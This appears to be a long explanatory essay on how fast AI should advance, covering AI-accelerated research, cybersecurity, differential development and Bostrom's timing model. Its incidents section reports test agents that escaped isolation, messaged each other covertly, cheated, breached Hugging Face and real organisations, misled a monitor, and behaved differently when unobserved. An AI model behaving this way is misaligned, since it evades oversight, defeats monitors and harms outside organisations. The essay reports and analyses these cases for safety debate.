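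If progress were fast but smooth, as Altman imagines, the smoothness would do little to help courts and parliaments keep up. AI advisers could help officials decide faster, but people would still have to understand and accept the decisions.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's own systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without any AI.

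Anthropic says the first comparison almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality, and that the staff's estimates are probably somewhat high too. A better-controlled test measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

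Writing code is only part of research, though. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and the other half deciding what to test and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work still takes her more than half a week, so her overall speed less than doubles.

There is less evidence on how well models decide what to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Its best model from November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Models may be improving at this, but the test doesn't show that they match researchers in ordinary work, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

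Scientific American points out that Anthropic is calling for a slowdown while being one of the leading AI developers. Anthropic also sells the product that these figures make look impressive. But outside measurements do show faster progress, with the length of task that AI can reliably complete doubling about every four months instead of every seven. That could be because AI is helping with the research, but companies have also been spending more on chips and staff.

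Ord doubts that using AI to improve AI will lead to runaway acceleration. In the older picture, developed by Yudkowsky, a single program rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can intervene. Ord sees a more gradual loop in which thousands of people and AI systems work together. He thinks coding may not be what holds research back, and that AI has not yet shown it can identify important problems or invent new designs. Even if AI had all of a researcher's skills, further progress might get harder and harder.

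According to the Forethought paper, progress will keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers makes the next one twice as good, but that one achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Past gains in software suggest that the condition may hold, and the paper puts the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at about 50 per cent. Ord's median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a century away.

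Since Ord's interview, AI systems have proved several famous mathematical conjectures, so it is harder to argue that they lack original ideas. The proofs do less to weaken his point about choosing problems, because people had already posed the conjectures and because a proof, unlike a research plan, is either right or wrong.

A short-lived acceleration could still do harm. Ord worries that AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and that a model with bad goals could pass them on to the successor it helps to design. He also worries that five years' progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise lead people to act. With cars and guns, people lived with weaker versions first and learned from the harm those versions did.

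### Do small failures teach?

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

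Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test would also check how they found the answer, though OpenAI's version didn't check this. A few refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sign of trouble to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. The people in charge of that response didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. The agents began using Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, and Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its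 models the next day.

A slower pace alone might not have prevented this. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chain of thought in much of its other work, but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

Afterwards, the company paused part of the training of its latest models, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to security and safety. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in that type of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set up a new internal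 process for reporting them.

Its disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to begin searching its own records two days later, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed.

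The companies took longer to understand the failures than to find them. In July, Anthropic described the cases mainly as mistakes in running the tests. By September, it had concluded that its models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. OpenAI at first thought it had mainly a security problem and later blamed the models' willingness to use forbidden means on hard tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. If stronger models arrive every few months, a company could easily deploy one before it has worked out what went wrong with the last.

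There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5, the model from its most worrying case, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the difference but found no single cause, and models may act differently when the danger is real. Better isolation won't cover every case either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

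People had learned much less from earlier, smaller failures. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents had been happening for a while". Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

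The law did not require OpenAI to disclose anything. Booth explains that California and New York make large developers report critical safety incidents only if the incidents risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the attack, but companies lobbied to weaken it. Booth adds that, as of July, no law governed the security of models that companies use only internally. Outside scrutiny has come through private agreements, such as Anthropic's agreement to give METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

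People can learn only from failures they notice. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in that attack left a long written record of what they were doing, but later ones may not. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer types of AI monitor would have missed that model's attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. If models get better at hiding failures as they become more capable, people could still experience a smooth rise in capability as a sudden disaster.

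### How fast attackers and defenders adapt

Criminals could use AI for attacks even if no AI escapes from a test. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to soon be as capable as its own. It warns that people may then deliberately use them for attacks that are faster, larger and better coordinated than human attackers can manage.

Some organisations are easy to break into even without such advances. In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Another year would help such organisations only if they used it to improve their security.

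Defenders have powerful tools too. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project, a single model found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software. Anthropic says the difficulty has moved from finding weaknesses to repairing them quickly enough. An attacker needs only one weakness and can start using a new model the day it comes out, but a hospital has to test each repair before installing it, in case it disables something patients depend on.

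Rules against misuse can also slow defenders down. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead used an open-weight Chinese model to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders.

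Defenders get a head start if they can use the best models before attackers have anything as good. Whether slower progress lengthens that head start depends on why the attackers' models lag behind. If progress slows everywhere and open-weight developers stay the same distance behind in ability, they take longer to close that distance, so defenders gain time. If only the leading companies slow down, the others catch up and the head start shrinks.

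Pace matters most when repairs have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Suppose each new generation of models exposes a set of weaknesses that takes defenders a year to repair, and they can work on only one set at a time. If four generations arrive two years apart, each set stays open for a year, or four years in total. If they arrive six months apart, the first set stays open for a year, the second for a year and a half, the third for two years and the fourth for two and a half, or seven years in total. But if defenders had enough staff to work on every set as soon as it appeared, the total would be four years at either speed. As with retraining, extra capacity can partly substitute for a slower pace.

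## Does it matter which abilities arrive first?

Defenders would also gain time if protective tools arrived earlier and dangerous ones later, even if AI as a whole improved just as quickly. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general policy of differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people might still influence the order. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons. That order could prevent an engineered pandemic, even if all the same inventions would exist by 2050 either way.

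*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, refines the idea and distinguishes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology changes the dangerous one, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but limits the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal. The policy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The paper concludes that people can sometimes do both, and that the policy can help even after a harmful technology has spread.

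Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries that an authority strong enough to hold back dangerous technologies could become dangerous itself. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He favours tools that make everyone harder to attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, because nobody has to decide who can be trusted with them. He focuses mainly on speeding up defence, though he has since said that governments should also be able to slow AI in an emergency.

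### Who finds the flaw first

An AI that can find flaws in software helps both the maintainers who fix them and the criminals who use them to break in. The harm depends on who has this ability first and how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them.

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that runs websites, and at first only defenders have the model. They take two months to write and release a repair. An online shop installs it one month after release, and a hospital ten months after. Because the repair is public, criminals can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The shop is therefore exposed for one month and the hospital for ten. If criminals had had the model from the start, those periods would have been three and twelve months. The head start shortens each one's exposure by two months, whereas updating as fast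 as the shop would shorten the hospital's by nine.

Defenders with access to the best closed models have only a short head start over people using open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If fixing a flaw takes longer than the current gap, criminals may find the flaw before it is fixed.

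OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a case where defenders used their time well. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently, so a criminal might have found it too. Over two months, PHP's maintainers wrote a fix while Cloudflare and others prepared protections for the day the flaw became public. Network companies like Cloudflare can block some attacks before they reach a website, which helps organizations that haven't installed the fix yet, such as a hospital.

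Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records by early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

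These figures exaggerate the backlog. They omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Maintainers also can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and by September Anthropic had reported only 8 per cent of its findings to them (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

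Someone also has to check the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, by VulnCheck's count. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Giving defenders the best model first helps much less if they lack the staff to act on what it finds.

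### Proving that a program can't crash

A maintainer who fixes one flaw can't be sure there isn't another. Formal verification offers more certainty because it proves mathematically that a program cannot fail in a specified way. It used to be too expensive for most software. The core of one operating system, seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code, yet verifying it took years of expert work, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec*. AI is well suited to writing these proofs because its errors are easy to catch. A small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects any that are invalid, and the AI then has to try again, as Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025).

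In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many other programs use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it but can't try every possible input. Claude proved for 239 test programs that no input smaller than 64 megabytes would cause a crash or a memory error. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

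The safety guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only the code that the tests reach, when that code runs one step at a time on a model of a RISC-V chip. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first proof covering a complete program on x86 chips.

A program can also be insecure without ever crashing, as when an online shop shows one customer another customer's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule out these bugs, someone has to write the rules down. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this for the messaging app Signal and proved, among other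 things, that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. A computer can check the 6.5 million lines of proofs, but the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust.

AI is less reliable at writing the rules than at proving that a program follows them. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI that translated the claim into formal language made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a conditional whose condition can never hold counts as true, so the false claim became provable. The checker would accept such a proof because the logic is sound and only the translation is wrong. Anthropic avoided some of this risk by taking its rules from existing tests.

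A proof that a library can't crash is much closer to purely protective than a tool that finds flaws, because the proof hardly helps an attacker. But the libraries' users are safer only if they install the repaired versions, and nobody has yet measured whether the project prevented any attacks.

### Taking the hacking out of a model

Developers can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. During training, the model had become steadily better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

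It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models:

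| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But the new training still raised the score by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have added without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model is also excellent at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. This supports a common objection to differential development, that general models gain abilities together, so a model that understands code well enough to write it can probably also work out how to break it.

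Moonshot's test is weak evidence of what filtering could achieve, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which already had some skill at hacking. The test also doesn't show whether someone could download the model and train the missing skill back in.

Filtering from the start has worked better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models that were tiny by current standards. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. Biological threats may be easier to filter because they depend more on particular facts and less on a general skill. But the models could still use dangerous information given to them in a prompt, so a model with web access might look up what was filtered out.

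When developers can't separate two abilities, they can still decide who gets the model first. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If that's right, defenders had at least three months to use the stronger models first.

### Tools that raise the value of labour

Order matters for work too, because an invention that makes a nurse more productive affects wages differently from one that replaces her. *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz began circulating in 2020, examines when a society should favour inventions that increase demand for labour, even if others would add more to output.

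Suppose a company can build one of two products. The first replaces staff, raising the owners' income by $16 million a year and cutting workers' income by $6 million, for a net gain of $10 million. The second helps staff do harder work, raising owners' income by $4 million and workers' by $5 million, for a net gain of $9 million. The owners prefer the first product because they don't bear the lost wages.

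If the government could transfer money without losses, the first product would be better for everyone, because the government could move $11 million from the owners to the workers and leave both groups with $5 million. But suppose a fifth of any transfer is lost to administration and to people working or investing less. Giving the workers $11 million then costs the owners $13.75 million and leaves them with $2.25 million, so both groups do at least as well with the second product. As Korinek and Stiglitz argue, the worse a country is at redistribution, the more it gains from steering.

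Taxes may instead push firms to replace workers with machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. At those rates, $100 worth of labour costs a firm $125, while a $110 machine that does the same job costs $115.50, so the firm buys the machine even though the worker would use fewer resources. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson recommended in 2023 that the government tax labour and machines more equally and fund research into AI that complements workers.

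Inventors respond to incentives like these. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers patented more clean technology when fuel prices were higher. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues found that machinery makers patented more automation when wages for low-skilled workers rose in the countries they sold to. So making labour cheaper relative to machines should produce less automation. No government has tried to steer AI this way on a large scale.

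AI can help workers in the meantime. In a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an AI assistant let agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. The less experienced agents gained most. But a company with a fixed number of complaints needs fewer agents if each works faster. The assistant had also learned from the best agents' conversations, and those conversations could help train an AI to replace agents.

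Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, as machines reduce the value of labour, steering technology to raise workers' pay will at first become more useful. Past some point, they expect it to sacrifice too much output for too little extra pay, and redistribution to work better. Steering is therefore useful mainly early in the transition, when it could keep people employed while governments build the means to support people who don't have jobs.

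### Medicine before general AI

Narrow systems, which do one kind of task, might deliver some of the benefits of superhuman AI early. Suppose superhuman AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and narrow medical systems could prevent 300,000 of them now. Each year spent waiting for superhuman AI would then result in 700,000 extra deaths instead of a million.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example of a narrow system. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and two of its creators received a share of a Nobel Prize for it, yet it can't write an email or break into a server. But a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine, and slow experiments limit what both narrow and general systems can do soon. More laboratories and faster clinical trials would bring cures sooner with either kind of system.

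Narrow systems aren't always safe. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company reported that they had modified a program that normally avoided toxic molecules to search for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

### Wrong guesses and unwilling rivals

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which could make a great difference if it came before many countries had long-range missiles. But a shield can also frighten rival countries, because a country that doesn't fear retaliation may be readier to strike first.

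AI safety research has had the same problem. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to millions of people, and the money sped up the race to build more capable AI.

Some choices are much easier, though. Better ventilation in schools and prompt software updates in hospitals would be hard to turn into weapons. Advice is a harder case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends widely deploying AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before progress speeds up. These tools could help officials keep pace, but an AI that is good at explaining evidence to a minister may also be good at misleading one. For cases like that, von Neumann recommended a long series of small decisions rather than a general formula,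 an approach that at least lets people correct a bad guess.

Competitors can also undo a developer's restraint. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points on its hacking test, and by its own count the model it released now does worse than DeepSeek's open model. Some rivals have also shown restraint. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed releasing its model's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks. But criminals need only one capable open model, so holding back works only as long as every developer at that level does it. Protective work doesn't depend on rivals in the same way. If a library's maintainers repair it and prove that it can't crash, everyone who installs the new version is safer, even if DeepSeek releases a more capable model.

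## What does waiting cost, and when is it worth it?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If superhuman AI could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would result in tens of millions of preventable deaths. But if it might kill everyone, a year spent making it safer could save far more lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait under different assumptions about these benefits and risks.

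Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Without the operation, the patient is unlikely to die today, but the danger adds up. The surgery may kill her, or it may give her many more years in better health. She might do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon, if she can survive until then. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as other writers have, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die.

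He counts only people alive now, and only how long and how well they live. He leaves out future generations, as well as more exotic questions such as whether AI systems matter morally. His results show what one moral view implies, and he doesn't claim that view is the right one.

### Now or never

Suppose first that people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about one in 1,400 a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, average remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if x is below 97 per cent.

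The limit is so high because success is assumed to give people 1,400 more years of life. If it gave them 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. At a risk of 97 per cent, people would have 42 years left on average, but that average combines a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies at once with a 3 per cent chance that people live 1,400 more years.

### The rule for waiting

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let p be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces this risk at a continuous rate r. If r is 0.1, the risk falls by about 9.5 per cent a year.

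During an extra year of waiting, people live through that year and the launch becomes safer. A fall of r × p in the risk is worth r × p/m₁ years of life, because people live for 1/m₁ years if the launch succeeds. But a fraction m₀ of people die before the launch, and each of them loses a (1 − p) chance of living those 1/m₁ years. So waiting is worthwhile as long as

1 + r × p/m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

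Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms in p shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom gets the same rule in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected life. If the risk starts at p₀ and is above this level, the wait in years is

(1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the rule gives these results:

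| Rate of safety progress (r) | Launch once risk is down to | Wait | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | none | 700 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 899 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 1,190 years |

Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when the rate of safety progress, r, is near 0.08. Progress at that rate is fast enough to be worth waiting for, but it takes years to add up. The wait is shorter when progress is very slow, because people die waiting for a launch that hardly gets any safer, and when progress is very fast, because the risk is soon so low that waiting longer gains little.

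These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is about 0.75 per cent a year (62 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people), because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore more than triples the number of deaths during a short wait. The true rate would rise as today's population aged, but even at 1 per cent, the wait when r is 0.1 would be nearly 18 years instead of 9.5, and people should no longer launch at once when r is 0.02.

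### Impatience, better lives and old age

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. At that rate, success less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

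Discounting lengthens the wait in this case, because it shrinks the prize but hardly changes the harm of dying soon. If life after the launch is also better, people have more reason to hurry. Starting again from a risk of 50 per cent:

| | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | no wait | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 21.7 years | 11.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 3% discounting, and life is twice as good after success | no wait | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |

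The prospect of a better life shortens the wait only up to a point, because the better that life would be, the more people lose if the launch fails. With a 3 per cent discount rate and r at 0.1, people should wait until the risk is below 35 per cent, however good life would be afterwards.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When Bostrom assumes they have the degree of caution that health economists typically find, the 6.7-year wait grows to a little over eight years.

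The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the basic rule, with r at 0.1 and a 50 per cent risk, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait less than a month for the risk to fall, while someone with sixty years left would wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and less time to spare, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

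The opposite would follow if people gained little from living past about seventy, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise because the extra years after a successful launch would be healthy. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in a study he cites would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

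His argument about the poor assumes that they would receive the new medicine. If only a tenth of people received it, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the other nine tenths would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit.

People should accept much less risk if AI mainly makes them richer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Each year of using AI therefore raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a risk equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption.

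As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further consumption. Once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, they should stop accepting the extinction risk from AI. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they reach that point after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they reach it after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4 per cent. Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, which helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high.

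*The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by letting society pause to work on safety. In August 2025, Houlden found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test the superintelligent system itself and use it in their work, then slow down again after they have solved the easiest problems.

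In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready in five years, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is 39 per cent when the system is ready. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, to 27 per cent, and by 25 per cent over the next year, to 20 per cent. That is the best time to launch, because the risk then falls by only 5 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that, so another year of waiting would reduce it by only one percentage point.

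If people could also choose how soon to build the system, then in the same scenario they should build it immediately and pause for the same 16 months before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, which would be worth it even though the risk would be 26 per cent instead of 20.

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but nobody has measured. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents outperformed two human researchers, which is some reason to expect such a burst. But OpenAI took about eight weeks, half the length of the assumed burst, just to understand what its agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. Hurrying would also leave five fewer years for hospitals to repair their software and for governments to expand retraining. And the plan fails if nobody can hold back a finished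 system, or if a badly designed pause moves the work to less careful developers.

Researchers would also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. In a version of the five-year scenario where people start out unsure of the risk, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Testing works only if decision-makers act on the results and the system doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

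### Counting people not yet born

Damon Binder's earlier model, published in 2021, has almost the same waiting rule but gives a very different answer. Binder wanted to maximise humanity's chance of surviving to reach its potential. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety equals this background risk. If the background risk of extinction is m a year and the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of r a year, the rule is to launch once the risk from AI has fallen to m/(m + r).

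Bostrom's rule is nearly identical to Binder's because m₁ is so small, but his m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying, whereas Binder's m is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If m is 0.1 per cent and r is 0.1, people should wait until the risk from AI is 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes 39 years instead of 9.5.

Binder's rule also shows how self-interest could make safety research backfire. A government that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would launch once the risk from AI fell to 9 per cent. If researchers shared a technique that cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8, that government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

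Even a little concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. A commenter on the forum LessWrong reran the basic model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

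Future generations don't always gain from delay, though. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish the danger of staying at one level of technology from the danger of moving to the next. Suppose humanity must pass through a period in which it can build terrible weapons but not yet defend against them, with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18 per cent if the period lasts 40 years and about 10 per cent if it lasts 20. But if most of the danger comes from launching superintelligence, hurrying doesn't remove that danger and leaves less time to reduce it.

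### Consent, lotteries and other medicine

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people and ignores what living people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and points out that the paper never mentions consent. He also fears that policymakers will treat the paper's results as advice.

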